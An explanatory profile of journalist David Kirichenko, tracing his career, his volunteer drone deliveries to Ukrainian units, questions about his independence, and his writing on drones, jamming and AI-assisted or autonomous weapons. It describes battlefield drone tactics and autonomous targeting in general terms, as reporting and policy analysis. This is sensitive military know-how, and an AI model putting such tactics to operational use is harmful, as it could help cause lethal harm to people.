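# David Kirichenko: career and writing on the war in Ukraine

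## Who is David Kirichenko, and what posts has he held?

David Kirichenko is a Ukrainian-American journalist who works freelance and is also an associate research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank in London. He writes about Russia's war on Ukraine, particularly both sides' use of drones and cyber operations, and does some of his reporting from the front. The *David Kirichenko* page on the national security site Lawfare lists the Atlantic Council, the Center for European Policy Analysis and The Economist among the outlets that have featured his work.

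Almost everything public about his career comes from his first-person articles and the short author notes that outlets print beside them. Contributors usually supply these notes themselves, so two outlets that agree about a post he has held may both be repeating what he told them.

### The war and its drones

The war began in 2014 in eastern Ukraine, where Russia set up and funded two breakaway "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. Kirichenko (2020) wrote in *Amazon's ambivalence is helping support for Russian forces and their proxies*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster Euronews, that by the spring of 2020 the war had killed more than 10,000 people and displaced another 1.5 million. Russia launched its full-scale invasion, a much larger attack on all of Ukraine, on 24 February 2022.

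Small drones do much of the killing in the war. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a cheap aircraft whose pilot wears goggles and steers by a live feed from its camera, often flying it straight into a target with explosives taped to the drone's frame. Surveillance drones, many of them commercial models such as the DJI Mavic, watch the battlefield and help direct fire. In *Inside Ukraine's Kill Zone, Where Drones Hunt Everything That Moves*, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade told Kirichenko (2026) how his team combines both types with artillery. An FPV needs seven to ten minutes to reach its target, and in that time a soldier on foot can change direction five times. Artillery can hit in under a minute once someone has located the target. The team therefore finds the target with a Mavic, uses artillery when speed matters, and sends an FPV when the strike needs precision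 or a longer pursuit. Another soldier said that without a Mavic to guide the pilot, the FPV's camera may show only trees.

Most of these drones depend on radio links, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio and navigation signals. It affects everyone nearby. Kirichenko lost his own GPS signal on the road out of the city of Dnipro, probably, he thought, because of Russian jamming. Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam because a thin cable connects them to their pilots. Crews on both sides leave them beside supply roads to wait for traffic. Engineers have also turned to AI-assisted targeting, software that helps a drone recognise or follow a target that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without another human decision. Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones, low-cost aircraft that destroy other drones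 in the air, including the long-range Shahed attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. The "kill zone" of Kirichenko's title is the strip of land behind the front where drones seek out and attack anything that moves.

### Family background

Kirichenko comes from a family of Ukrainian evangelical Christians who emigrated to the United States in the 1990s, part of a wave he describes in Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukrainian-American Evangelicals don't lobby for Ukraine*. Soviet officials arrested, fined and dismissed practising Protestants and kept most of them out of university. In 1989 the US Congress passed the Lautenberg Amendment, which let persecuted religious minorities resettle as refugees. By Kirichenko's figures, some 500,000 Soviet evangelicals, most of them from Ukraine, eventually came as refugees or to join relatives. Whole congregations moved to the Pacific Northwest and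 California. Kirichenko remembers large Ukrainian church gatherings from his childhood, but he criticises the community for never putting much pressure on Washington to support Ukraine. He argues that Soviet repression left it distrustful of government, open to conspiracy theories and with only a weak sense of Ukrainian identity.

Kirichenko traces his motive to his grandfather. In an essay that Asia Times excerpted from a longer piece for Harvard's Ukrainian Research Institute, he recalls being the only one of nearly two dozen grandchildren who would sit and listen to his grandfather's stories. During the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33, a cart came by almost daily for the dead, and his grandfather could earn a slice of bread by helping to load it. German forces captured his grandfather in the Second World War. American soldiers freed him and he chose to go home, but the Soviet authorities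 locked him in a train car and deported him to a labour camp in eastern Ukraine. He later settled in the Donbas, the eastern region where war broke out in 2014. Kirichenko visited the east as a teenager in 2009 and again in 2017, when he found bullet holes in the street signs. He writes that the full-scale invasion turned the fight for freedom into "a life mission of mine". The family history rests on his word, and Mriya Report, a podcast that gives a similar outline of refugees and Soviet persecution, also relied on him as its source.

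### Editor, programme manager, board member

The author notes that outlets have published for him list no university or degree. His earliest dated post is as an editor at Euromaidan Press. Euronews introduced him as an editor there and a "civic activist" in April 2020, nearly two years before the full-scale invasion. Asia Times later called him a "journalist-activist", and his essay there describes the war as a battle of good versus evil.

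Ukrainian volunteers launched Euromaidan Press in 2014 as an English-language online newspaper, according to its *About Us* page. It is named after the Euromaidan protests against Ukraine's then president. The paper, which is also a registered non-governmental organisation, publishes news, translations and analysis. It describes itself as non-partisan, while its mission includes fighting Russian disinformation. It has an editor-in-chief and a small team of journalists and translators, but two of the people it lists under "Volunteers" are also editors. One of them teaches German and English in Switzerland and speaks of providing "linguistic support", so the title of editor can cover different kinds of work. Neither Kirichenko nor the paper has said whether his editorship was paid or what he edited. He also wrote for the paper, including the article on evangelicals.

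For at least part of that time, he was a technical program manager at Amazon, according to the World Affairs Council's page *David Kirichenko*. The page doesn't describe his duties, but people with that title usually plan and coordinate engineering projects shared by several teams. The page is undated, but it mentions his volunteering with refugees after the full-scale invasion, so it dates from 2022 or later.

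Kirichenko's job at Amazon is surprising because he criticised the company in a 2020 piece for Euronews. He accused it of profiting from third-party sellers who offered stickers and other goods with the banner of the Donetsk "people's republic". He argued that this broke Amazon's rule against products that glorify hatred or violence, and the company had earlier removed goods with Nazi themes. He also wrote that Ukraine's embassy in Washington had spent more than a year asking for the goods to be removed and had received no answer. Euronews mentioned no connection between him and Amazon. No source dates his start there, so it is unclear whether he already worked for the company when he wrote the piece.

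The council's note also records that he "has served" on Seattle's Community Technology Advisory Board, a group of residents who advise the city on information and communications technology policy. Its members' interests range from broadband prices to privacy and AI. According to the City of Seattle's *Who We Are*, the mayor appoints six of the board's ten members and the city council appoints four. Members serve staggered two-year terms, except for a young adult whom the mayor appoints for one year. It is unclear which seat Kirichenko held.

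The available records only partly show when he served on the board. He is not among the ten members the board thanked by name in the City of Seattle's *Community Technology Advisory Board, Year 2020 Accomplishments*, or among the current members, whose terms run to the end of 2026 or 2027. He therefore probably served either before 2020 or in the years just after it. The role involved advising the city on its technology, which is far removed from weapons.

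### The Henry Jackson Society

Kirichenko's main institutional post today is at the Henry Jackson Society. The Kyiv Post's note on another of its fellows, *Stepan Stepanenko*, describes the society as a foreign policy and national security think tank. The society's page *David Kirichenko* dates his fellowship to 2023 and lists his fields as autonomous systems, cyber warfare, irregular warfare and military strategy. The page gives his title as "associate fellow" and the society elsewhere uses the full form, "associate research fellow", but there is no sign that these are different jobs.

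The society has published no terms for Kirichenko's associate research fellowship, so the role can be judged mainly from his public work. The society has published a report by him and also publicises his work for others. Short notices on its site direct readers to an article on military technology that he wrote for the Kyiv Independent and to a Forces News item that mentioned his time on the front. At many think tanks, an associate fellow is an outside contributor who offers expertise and gains an affiliation but is not on staff. Kirichenko's continued freelancing would fit that arrangement.

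The society's profile also lists Kirichenko as a former Mosaic Taiwan fellow. The fellowship, a programme of Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, brings emerging leaders from the United States and Canada to the island for policy discussions and cultural visits, according to Oregon State University's *Izabel Kickner named 2025 Mosaic Taiwan Fellow* (2025). It is a short exchange, not a research post. The profile does not give the year he took part.

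His other distinction is the Sally Gorton leadership award, which he received from Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator for Washington State. The only source for the award is the society's profile, which cites his "hard work, public service, inspiration, integrity and leadership". The award presumably honours the senator's wife. Gorton married Sally Clark, a Seattle Times reporter, in 1958, according to the Mainstream Republicans of Washington's *Highlights from the News Honoring Former U.S. Senator and Attorney General*. He died in August 2020, so if he presented the award in person, it was for Kirichenko's civic work rather than his later reporting on the full-scale invasion.

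### Which posts are current

None of the organisations has announced his departure, so the only way to tell Kirichenko's old posts from his present ones is to compare his author notes. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, has a note on its page *David Kirichenko*, and the technology podcast Reality 2.0, which had him as a guest in July 2023, has another. The Kyiv Independent and UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian outlets that publish in English, each have an author page titled *David Kirichenko*. The two newest notes date from the summer of 2026. One accompanies the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *New frontline report from David Kirichenko* (2026), and the other is *David Kirichenko* in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College.

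| Author note | Date | Posts given |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko, Euronews | April 2020 | Euromaidan Press |
| World Affairs Council | Undated, 2022 or later | Freelance journalist; Euromaidan Press; Amazon; Seattle board (past) |
| Wilson Center | Undated, 2022 or later | Freelance journalist; Euromaidan Press |
| Reality 2.0 | July 2023 | Freelance journalist; Euromaidan Press |
| Kyiv Independent | Undated | Freelance journalist; Henry Jackson Society |
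| Lawfare | Undated | Henry Jackson Society |
| UNITED24 Media | Undated, about late 2025 or after | Freelance journalist; Henry Jackson Society |
| Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute | July 2026 | Freelance journalist |
| War Room | August 2026 | Henry Jackson Society |

Kirichenko was still introduced as an editor at Euromaidan Press as late as July 2023, but none of the biographical notes that list his Henry Jackson Society fellowship mention the editorship. He probably gave it up after that July, around the time he joined the society or later. The newspaper's team page, which is recent enough to link to a history of the paper up to 2025, doesn't list him among its staff or volunteers.

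However, a post's absence from a biographical note is weak evidence on its own that he did not hold it. Harvard's July 2026 note omits the Henry Jackson Society, but War Room still listed him there in August. Harvard's note introduced a piece of frontline journalism and described him as a journalist. It mentioned instead his part in the first Georgia-Ukraine Seminar, on journalism in times of war, which the Temerty Contemporary Ukraine Program ran.

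The Amazon job is the hardest to place in his career, because only the World Affairs Council mentions it and neither Amazon nor Kirichenko has published a start or end date. In his report from the kill zone, Kirichenko writes that he pays for his own trips to the front and has no corporate insurance. This describes the terms on which he reports and doesn't rule out a salary from another job.

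## How did he come to write about drones and military technology?

Kirichenko's volunteer work led him to write about drones. In the first year of the full-scale invasion, he helped refugees and wrote mostly about football, language and daily life. Soldiers asked him for surveillance drones in the summer of 2023, and he began writing about the equipment he was bringing them. By mid-2024, he was publishing policy articles on Ukraine's drone industry.

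### Refugees, football and blackouts

After February 2022, Kirichenko volunteered with Ukrainian refugees in Mexico, Romania, the United States and Ukraine, according to the introduction to his Asia Times account of a later trip. There were Ukrainian refugees in Mexico because thousands flew there in the spring of 2022 to ask for entry at the US border.

His work in Romania is better documented. He translated for the Red Cross at the Ukrainian border and for refugees at a shelter, where children told him they had watched their grandparents bleed to death. According to Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *New in "Volunteering for Ukraine"*, Suhail Mirza, who had no earlier connection to Ukraine, put him in touch with the shelter, then bought a ticket and came too. When Kirichenko had to leave, he asked Ukrainian football fans on Twitter for a replacement. A half-Ukrainian, half-Brazilian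 man named Genani, who had never met him, travelled for nearly 30 hours to take over as the shelter's main translator. Kirichenko later raised money for drones in much the same way, by appealing to people online.

On a trip to Ukraine in 2022, he met Dobra Sprava, a non-profit in Dnipro that takes aid to front-line towns and evacuates civilians. He worked with two of its volunteers, Alina Holovko and Oleksandr Dovhal, in Bakhmut while Russian forces were besieging the city. He had therefore seen the fighting at close range before he began writing about its weapons.

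His articles from that winter are about other subjects, such as the use of Ukrainian in football. In *Zorya Luhansk seems immune to the wave of Ukrainisation in football*, Kirichenko (2022) complained that the club had held out while the rest of the country's football became more Ukrainian. At about the same time he wrote *Igor Jovićević and the Football Club Shakhtar Donetsk Speak Ukrainian in Solidarity* for the Wilson Center, a profile of Shakhtar's Croatian coach, who had learned Ukrainian when clubs expected foreigners to learn Russian. Shakhtar had lost its home city in 2014 and its Brazilian players in 2022, but Jovićević's team, with ten Ukrainians in it, beat the German club RB Leipzig 4–1.

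In early 2023 Kirichenko wrote about life without electricity for the Kennan Institute, which was then the Wilson Center's programme on Russia and its neighbours. Drones appear in that article only as a danger to cities. He explained that the slow Iranian models gave people time to reach a shelter, whereas a ballistic missile could land before any alarm sounded. He wrote more about how people coped. Hospitals put off planned operations, and people in flats stored power in car batteries because generators have to stand outdoors.

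Kirichenko's author page at Emerging Europe, another outlet he wrote for, shows a similar pattern. Nearly half of the eleven articles listed there are about football, and most of the others are about the diaspora, national identity or online activists who use memes against Russian propaganda. None of the summaries mentions drones. The latest article compares hackers in Belarus and Ukraine.

Hackers were also the subject of an article he wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), apparently in late 2023. It covers the IT Army, a loose force of volunteers who attack Russian websites, mostly by flooding them with more requests than they can handle. The subject combined his earlier interest in volunteers with his newer interest in military technology. Kirichenko noted that the damage was temporary, because the owners restored their servers and improved their protection. He also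 raised the legal problem of civilians, some of them foreigners, taking part in a war from their computers.

### August 2023: soldiers ask for drones

By then, a trip to Ukraine had changed what he wrote about. Kirichenko went in August 2023, his third visit since the full-scale invasion, and stayed for more than three weeks. Before he left, he asked Holovko to find out what soldiers needed most. Surveillance drones and Starlink terminals, which connect a unit to the internet by satellite, topped her list. He asked friends, family and everyone else he knew for money, and flew to Krakow in Poland with several large bags of equipment. A Ukrainian soldier named Pasha then drove him 1,278 kilometres to Dnipro.

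Much of the trip was ordinary aid work, delivering food to towns without shops or electricity and evacuating people. Kirichenko also took the drones to army units and interviewed the soldiers who received them. One unit described a night attack in which dozens of Russians charged its trenches. A drone happened to be overhead, so the defenders saw the attackers in time to call in artillery. Soldiers also used drones to carry water and ammunition to positions under constant bombardment.

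He saw the system at work with Kondor, a special unit of the National Guard's 1st Presidential Brigade, near the eastern town of Kreminna. Most of its soldiers had some technical background, which they said they needed to handle the software and modify the drones. Surveillance drones covered the unit's whole sector and streamed video to base, where commanders could watch all of it at once. Operators who spotted a tank or a group of soldiers called in artillery. Other drones attacked directly. Kirichenko watched on a screen as a Russian soldier put his head out of a trench, and shortly afterwards saw a drone drop a grenade there.

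Nearly all the units Kirichenko met said that every drone they had came from volunteers and foundations. He wrote that the government had become better at buying drones, but that the need was too great. Oleksiy, a senior lieutenant in the 47th Separate Mechanized Brigade, told him that his soldiers had lost 94 of 100 donated drones in two weeks of fighting near Robotyne, in the south.

That is nearly seven drones a day. The only source for the figure is one officer. It covers a period of heavy fighting and doesn't separate drones that crashed from those that Russian forces jammed or shot down. It still shows why donations could not keep up. A friend of Kirichenko's later paid more than $2,000 for a single DJI Mavic 3 Pro, and at that price 94 drones would cost about $190,000. By March 2024, Kirichenko, Holovko and Dovhal had together delivered dozens of drones since the start of the full-scale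 invasion, possibly fewer than Oleksiy's soldiers lost in two weeks.

Kirichenko had set out to give soldiers equipment, and learned that they used it up almost like ammunition. Units needed a steady supply and had to do much of the work of finding it themselves. Andriy, another soldier in the 47th Brigade, told him that they had to run their own supply chains, asking for repair money on social media and buying vehicles to replace those they lost in battle.

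### March 2024: the crowdfunded front

When Kirichenko returned in March 2024, US aid had stalled in Congress and Russia had taken the eastern town of Avdiivka. He found Americans and the Ukrainian diaspora losing interest, and the online channels where volunteers organised were growing quieter. He now gave every unit he visited a Mavic drone or an attack drone. A senior Ukrainian military official had recently said that "crowdfunded drones" were holding off the Russian advance.

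Vasyl Shyshola, who commanded a reconnaissance unit in the 128th Separate Mountain Assault Brigade, explained how the crowdfunding worked. A unit posts video of its drones hitting Russian vehicles, some viewers donate, and the unit buys more drones with the money. Shyshola considered a good social media channel a necessity. The money probably goes to the units with the best footage, since video of an exploding tank draws more viewers than a night of surveillance footage of an empty treeline.

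Kostyantyn Mynailenko, who led a similar unit in the Liut Brigade of the national police, said Russia had a stable supply of drones straight from China, while his unit had to order Chinese drones through Europe. His unit was also short of artillery, and he felt constantly outgunned.

To raise more money, Kirichenko bought six Ukrainian flags, had soldiers sign them and sold them in the United States for $500 each. Holovko spent the $3,000 on attack drones for units that storm Russian trenches. Kirichenko's next idea came from Dmytro Lysenko, a drone pilot in the 109th Separate Territorial Defense Brigade, who thanked him for a Mavic drone by sending a picture of a bomb with Kirichenko's name on it. The two men turned this into a campaign, which Kirichenko describes in his second article on the trip. He advertised on X and collected the donations, and Lysenko wrote each donor's message on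 a bomb and sent back a photograph. Within weeks they had bought everything on the unit's wish list.

Lysenko died in a Russian strike soon afterwards, before Kirichenko could publish an interview with him. The account is much sadder than the one from the summer before, when Kirichenko still sensed optimism about Ukraine's counteroffensive. Norman, Lysenko's commander, had always been cheerful, but now seemed cold and distracted. After Kirichenko got home, he decided that Norman had seemed cold because he had watched his men die.

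With the 109th, he also saw early signs of the unmanned technology that was coming. The unit had a new Backfire K1 drone from the government, and its soldiers were testing a radio-controlled car that they planned to fill with explosives and drive into a Russian trench.

Harvard's Ukrainian Research Institute published the original of this account in June 2024. Around the same time, he wrote *Ukraine's innovative drone industry helps counter Putin's war machine* for the Atlantic Council, signing it as a fellow of the Henry Jackson Society. The article treats the shortage he had encountered in the trenches as a matter of industrial policy. He wrote that Ukraine was losing thousands of drones a month, so it had to keep them cheap. It now had more than 200 manufacturers and aimed to build a million FPV drones that year. He has also kept some of his older interests. His author page at UNITED24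 Media lists an article on the divisions among Ukrainian Americans alongside one on drones and the cost of defending Europe.

### Summer 2025: with the 110th Brigade

Kirichenko's best-known front-line account describes a visit to the 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade in the summer of 2025. The Harvard institute published it in July 2026, a year after the battle it describes. He had already told the story in *'True Fear.' A Day on Ukraine's Drone Wall* (Kirichenko, 2025), which appeared on 12 August 2025 in Trench Art, a newsletter by the military journalist David Axe. Asia Times also ran a similar text.

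The versions differ in places. In both earlier texts, he recalls spending nearly a week with another drone unit in the town of Chasiv Yar the year before. His distance from Russian lines there is 1.5 kilometres in Asia Times and two miles, about twice as far, in Trench Art. Kirichenko describes one of the strikes more cautiously in the 2026 version. In Asia Times, the crew chases a Russian motorcyclist until "they find their shot" and an explosion fills the screen. In 2026, he adds that several operators were talking over one another and that they could not immediately confirm any casualties.

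In 2023 and 2024, he had reached the front by making his own deliveries. This time, Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas Ukraine, steered him away from a brigade she thought could not protect him and introduced him to a commander in the 110th. He showed his press credentials and rode in on an army supply run with Ryan Van Ert, an American filmmaker.

The fighting had changed more than the way Kirichenko got access to it. Kondor's surveillance drones had mostly found targets for artillery. Bohdan, the pilot in the 110th's bunker, spent hours flying FPV drones into Russian soldiers, though he still worked with artillery. He told Kirichenko that the army had expanded its use of drones after the battle for Avdiivka, when US aid stopped, and would have relied on them less if it had had more shells. Mynailenko had described the same shortage in March 2024, while it was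 still going on.

Drones had also made the journey one of the worst dangers. In the year after Chasiv Yar, the kill zone had grown to 10–15 kilometres from the front, according to the Asia Times version. As the truck that had brought Kirichenko in drove back, a Russian drone narrowly missed it. Another drone killed the driver some months later. The few infantry at the front acted mainly as spotters and fought only when Russian soldiers reached their positions.

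His way of counting also changed, from lives saved to people killed. In 2023 Oleksiy had promised American donors that each drone would save at least one life. In 2026 Kirichenko quoted the head of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, Robert Brovdi, who put the cost of killing one Russian infantryman at $882. Bohdan wrote the number of dead in a notebook after every strike. Kirichenko lost count during the day and chose not to ask for the total. He was uneasy at seeing "human lives reduced to marks on a page", a concern he did not express in his account of Kondor's grenade.

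### Can he report on units he supplies?

Kirichenko gives equipment to units, raises money for them and then writes about them. No named critic appears to have objected to this in print. Hostile readers commenting on his Asia Times articles dispute his view of Russian and Ukrainian history, not his deliveries. But newsrooms commonly tell reporters to avoid such ties to the people they cover, and their reasons apply to his work too.

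Kirichenko is close to some of the people he writes about, most clearly his friend Lysenko, who received a drone from him, ran a fundraising campaign with him and gave him an interview for a report on drones. The bomb that inspired the campaign carried a message in Kirichenko's name, "For our ancestors and for the freedom of my people". A reporter that close to his subjects may go easy on them, and the units have reason to tell a man who brings drones that they badly need more. Oleksiy gave Kirichenko the figure of 94 lost drones just after Kirichenko had delivered one, and followed it with an appeal to the American public. The figure may be accurate, but it needs a second source.

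Kirichenko's belief that the war is between good and evil may also affect which claims he questions. Bohdan told him that the Russians attacking the 110th were drug users, convicts or people deep in debt. Kirichenko printed this without any other evidence of who they were.

In his front-line accounts, he describes the deliveries in detail, including handing over drones himself. The Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute also tells readers that he regularly takes supplies to military units, and it links to a Ukrainian charity for those who want to help. He discloses less in his policy articles. The Atlantic Council identified him only as a Henry Jackson Society fellow, so its readers would not have learned that he had been buying drones for soldiers that spring.

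The deliveries also got him access that a visiting reporter might not have had. Kondor's soldiers drove him to their base, and the 109th took him into the field on two trips. He could see how much Norman had changed because he had known him before. But he did not always need to donate to a unit to get access, as his account of the 110th mentions no donation.

He also writes about bad news, such as exhausted soldiers, heavy losses and a lack of artillery. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because reporting shortages helps him raise money and supports his case for more Western aid. He linked the shortages to Western aid in an interview with Mriya Report, saying that some soldiers felt betrayed by how little the West had sent.

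Other details are harder to explain as advocacy. A medic told him that newly trained colleagues had gathered six wounded men in one building, against instructions, and that Russian artillery then killed everyone inside. A soldier complained that many of the men still alive were cowards who had run away. Even in the essay where he calls the war a battle of good and evil, Kirichenko writes that many older people in the bombarded towns no longer cared who ruled them, as long as they had food and shelter.

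## Where does he publish, and what does he argue?

Kirichenko writes for think tanks, journals of law and military affairs, and news and opinion sites. He usually bases his articles on interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and analysts, and often ends with advice to Western governments.

| Outlet | What it is | One article | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPA | US think tank | Ukraine's volunteer IT Army | November 2023 |
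| Atlantic Council | US think tank | Ukraine's drone industry | Mid-2024 |
| Lowy Institute | Australian think tank | The cost of interceptor drones | By October 2025 |
| Lawfare | National security law site | AI-enabled drones | December 2024 |
| Articles of War | West Point's blog on the law of war | The autonomous arms race | February 2025 |
| Small Wars Journal | Online journal on irregular warfare | The IT Army | March 2025 |
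| War Room | US Army War College's online journal | AI in modern warfare | 2025 |
| Forbes | US business magazine | How Russia adapted to drones | July 2026 |
| The National Interest | US foreign policy magazine | Strikes on Russian energy | February 2025 |
| Kyiv Independent | Ukrainian news site | The IT Army | Mid-2024 |
| UNITED24 Media | Ukrainian government outlet | Divisions among Ukrainian Americans | Undated |

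Most of this is edited opinion or commentary. The Kyiv Independent labels his article as opinion, and CEPA and the Atlantic Council print notices that the views are the author's own. His Forbes articles appear on a contributor's page, separate from staff reporting. The CEPA and Small Wars Journal articles are closer to reporting because they contain original interviews. His front-line accounts for Harvard are also closer to reporting. None of the articles in the table appears to have been peer-reviewed. His author note in the Kyiv Post credits him with work in peer-reviewed journals but doesn't identify the articles.

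UNITED24 Media is part of the Ukrainian government's United24 initiative, which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy launched in 2022 to raise money for the country. US Army institutions publish War Room and Articles of War, although War Room carries a disclaimer that its authors do not speak for the army.

The same Kyiv Post note lists citations of his work in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies* and by a research centre at the University of Maryland. Wikipedia's entry *IT Army of Ukraine* cites his 2023 CEPA article. The Henry Jackson Society says that Forces News, a British military news service, quoted him after his report on NATO.

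Kirichenko reuses material, so he has made fewer separate arguments than his long list of outlets suggests. His Kyiv Independent article opens with the same text as *Ukraine's IT hacker army requires a non-technical solution to scale* (Kirichenko, 2024), which the magazine New Eastern Europe published that July. A passage about who will repair broken robots appears almost word for word in both Lawfare and War Room.

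### Why jamming leads to AI

In *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, an article for Lawfare, Kirichenko (2024) describes how Russian jamming disrupts FPV drones. A pilot needs a working radio link until the moment of impact, but Russian jammers broadcast on the drone's frequencies at much higher power, and some pilots lose their signal within a mile. Pilots can hop between frequencies, but software can predict the hops. During the battle for Avdiivka, some flew their drones more than eight kilometres around the battlefield to avoid the jammers.

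With AI-assisted targeting, the drone locks on to the image of the target the pilot chose and steers itself the rest of the way, so the last part of the flight depends less on the link to the pilot. A pilot with the callsign Lexus, from the Kondor unit, said the addition cost $100 to $200 per drone. In War Room, Kirichenko (2025) reported that by 2025 Lyuba Shipovich of Dignitas Ukraine put the cost as low as $25. Training data is the harder problem, because developers need footage of how tanks drive and soldiers move. One Ukrainian non-profit had collected two million hours of video from drone crews.

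Kirichenko has stated his main figure for the benefits of AI with more certainty over time, without new evidence. In December 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the government-backed technology accelerator BRAVE1, told him that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and projected that AI could raise this to around 80%. Two months later, Kirichenko and a co-author wrote in Articles of War that, according to the latest estimates, AI had produced this increase. In War Room he wrote that AI had "already boosted" accuracy to about 80%. Neither later article cites a trial or a count of strikes, so the figure is best read as Makarchuk's forecast.

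Other analysts were more cautious. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, described what AI drones could do once the two armies had successfully integrated them. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found progress in partial autonomy but called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration.

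The technology has since spread. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), an August article probably by Kirichenko, describes Ukrainian drones that strike supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front and lock on to targets on their own. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front. But according to the article, many manufacturers had rushed out targeting systems that did not work well, and the industry still lacked trusted tests for comparing them.

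### How people and software share the task

Kirichenko's clearest description of the division of labour is in a 2025 article for CEPA and comes from Heorhii Volkov, commander of the Yasni Ochi ("Clear Eyes") drone unit. A surveillance drone spots a Russian vehicle, Volkov orders a strike, and the crew launches a drone about 20 kilometres from the target. The radio link is poor, but the software stays locked on the vehicle and the drone dives. Other drones then confirm the hit.

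The software makes basic mistakes around trees and can misidentify the glint of a puddle as a vehicle, so operators have to check each automatic lock. Volkov's account suggests that AI helps a crew finish an attack over a bad connection but cannot yet be relied on to find the right target. Kirichenko adds that simpler fibre-optic drones still dominated the battlefield, which means that AI was not the main answer to jamming.

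Some of the soldiers he interviews want to keep the current division of work between people and AI. Danylo, a pilot in the 108th Territorial Defense Brigade, accepts AI guidance once a person has identified the target. Vasyl Shyshola, the reconnaissance commander, would go further and limit AI to guiding munitions to coordinates that people have set.

### Machines that decide to kill

Kirichenko's basic position on autonomous weapons dates from mid-2024, when he wrote for CEPA that machines that can decide to kill would probably require new international rules, but that Ukraine had to press on, "no matter the consequences". In Lawfare that December, he dropped that phrase and wrote that Ukraine had "little choice" but to continue.

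The main reason came from Lexus, who said that if Ukraine fell behind, Russia would build autonomous drones first and would not care how many innocent people they killed. Paul Lushenko, an assistant professor at the US Army War College, disagreed in the same article. He said Ukraine should slow down and train its software to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Otherwise it could lose international legitimacy, and the United States might then stop supplying weapons. Kirichenko sides with Lexus in his conclusion without answering this point, although Ukraine could also lose the war if it lost American weapons.

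He considered regulation in more detail in *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), an Articles of War piece for the Lieber Institute that he wrote with Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology. They thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely because states expect the weapons to give them an advantage. Many of the parts, such as the small Raspberry Pi computer, are also ordinary commercial products that governments can hardly restrict. As the next best solution, they suggested that each state set its own limits, guided by emerging international norms.

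They recognised that this leaves the restrained side exposed. If Ukraine trains its software to spare civilians, Russian soldiers can dress as civilians. In May 2025 Kirichenko reported that Russian troops were already using civilian clothes and cars. He covers the subject most fully, and with the most concern, in *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote that Ukraine had changed its drone training to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats, which made automated drones more likely to hit civilians, wounded soldiers or even Ukraine's own troops. Illia, a soldier in the 13th National Guard Brigade, had seen AI guidance lock on to vehicles whether or not they were civilian. He still praised the technology and wanted Ukraine to answer Russian violations in kind.

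Kirichenko called this a "race to the bottom" and expected it to continue unless governments intervened. He noted that 166 states had voted for a UN resolution in December 2024 that proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Ukraine was among the 15 that abstained, which suggests that it also wanted to keep its options open.

His articles differ on whether Russia lets drones strike without a human decision. With Bendett, he wrote that the Russian military still left the final decision to a person, at least for now. Three months later he cited Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, who said Russia was deploying drones that found and struck targets without an operator. Russia may have changed its practice in between, or the sources may disagree. The difference matters because Kirichenko's case for pressing on depends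 on how little restraint Russia shows.

### Is Ukraine ahead of Russia?

Volkov told Kirichenko that the two sides had "rough parity" in technology. In his view, Ukraine makes changes faster and Russia produces more, so neither keeps an advantage for long. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, was gloomier in an autumn 2025 article for CEPA. He said the real competition was in mass-producing a few useful inventions, and that Russia had learned this before Ukraine did.

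Some of Kirichenko's larger claims could be true even if Ukraine is only level with Russia. In *Drone superpower*, an article for the Atlantic Council, he presents Ukraine as a country with lessons to teach its NATO allies, but it could be well ahead of them without being ahead of Russia. In spring 2026 he wrote for CEPA that the annual capacity of Ukraine's defence industry had grown 50-fold to $50 billion, which compares Ukraine with its own past rather than with Russia.

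The Strategist concluded in August 2026 that Ukraine "retains an edge" over Russia in autonomous systems, which is harder to reconcile with Volkov's view. The article attributes the edge to Western partnerships and fast innovation, which is close to the strength Volkov described. But it also says Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and describes new Russian drones that recognise targets and relay signals to one another to resist jamming. This better supports a Ukrainian lead in the speed of development than in the weapons themselves.

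Kirichenko makes his strongest claim at the Lowy Institute, where he defends Donald Trump's statement that Ukraine can win back all the territory Russia has taken. He argues that strikes on Russian infrastructure are making the war too expensive for the Kremlin. In The National Interest in February 2025, he had argued more modestly that strikes on energy sites might encourage peace talks. Economic damage could bring Russia to negotiate, but to retake land, Ukrainian soldiers would still have to advance under Russian drones, which is very difficult given the parity at the front.

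### Lessons for NATO

The Henry Jackson Society published his longest policy work, *Military lessons for NATO from the Russia-Ukraine war* (Kirichenko, 2024), on 9 October 2024. In it, he argued that NATO should learn from Ukraine's use of cheap commercial technology, because the first large-scale drone war was turning into the first AI-driven one. He also blamed the Biden administration's hesitation for encouraging Russia and pushing Ukraine towards riskier strategies.

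Euromaidan Press, where Kirichenko had been an editor, summarised his argument favourably and in more detail in *Ukraine's digital forces eclipse NATO arms* (2024). He wrote that Western aid had "kept Ukraine alive but refused to let it win". At times Russia fired ten shells for each Ukrainian one. Western drones cost three to five times as much as comparable models and were often hard to repair. Ukraine had to pull its American Abrams tanks back from the front because drones could destroy them. He wanted NATO countries to deliver weapons faster, let Ukraine fire them into Russia and move some production and repair to Ukraine.

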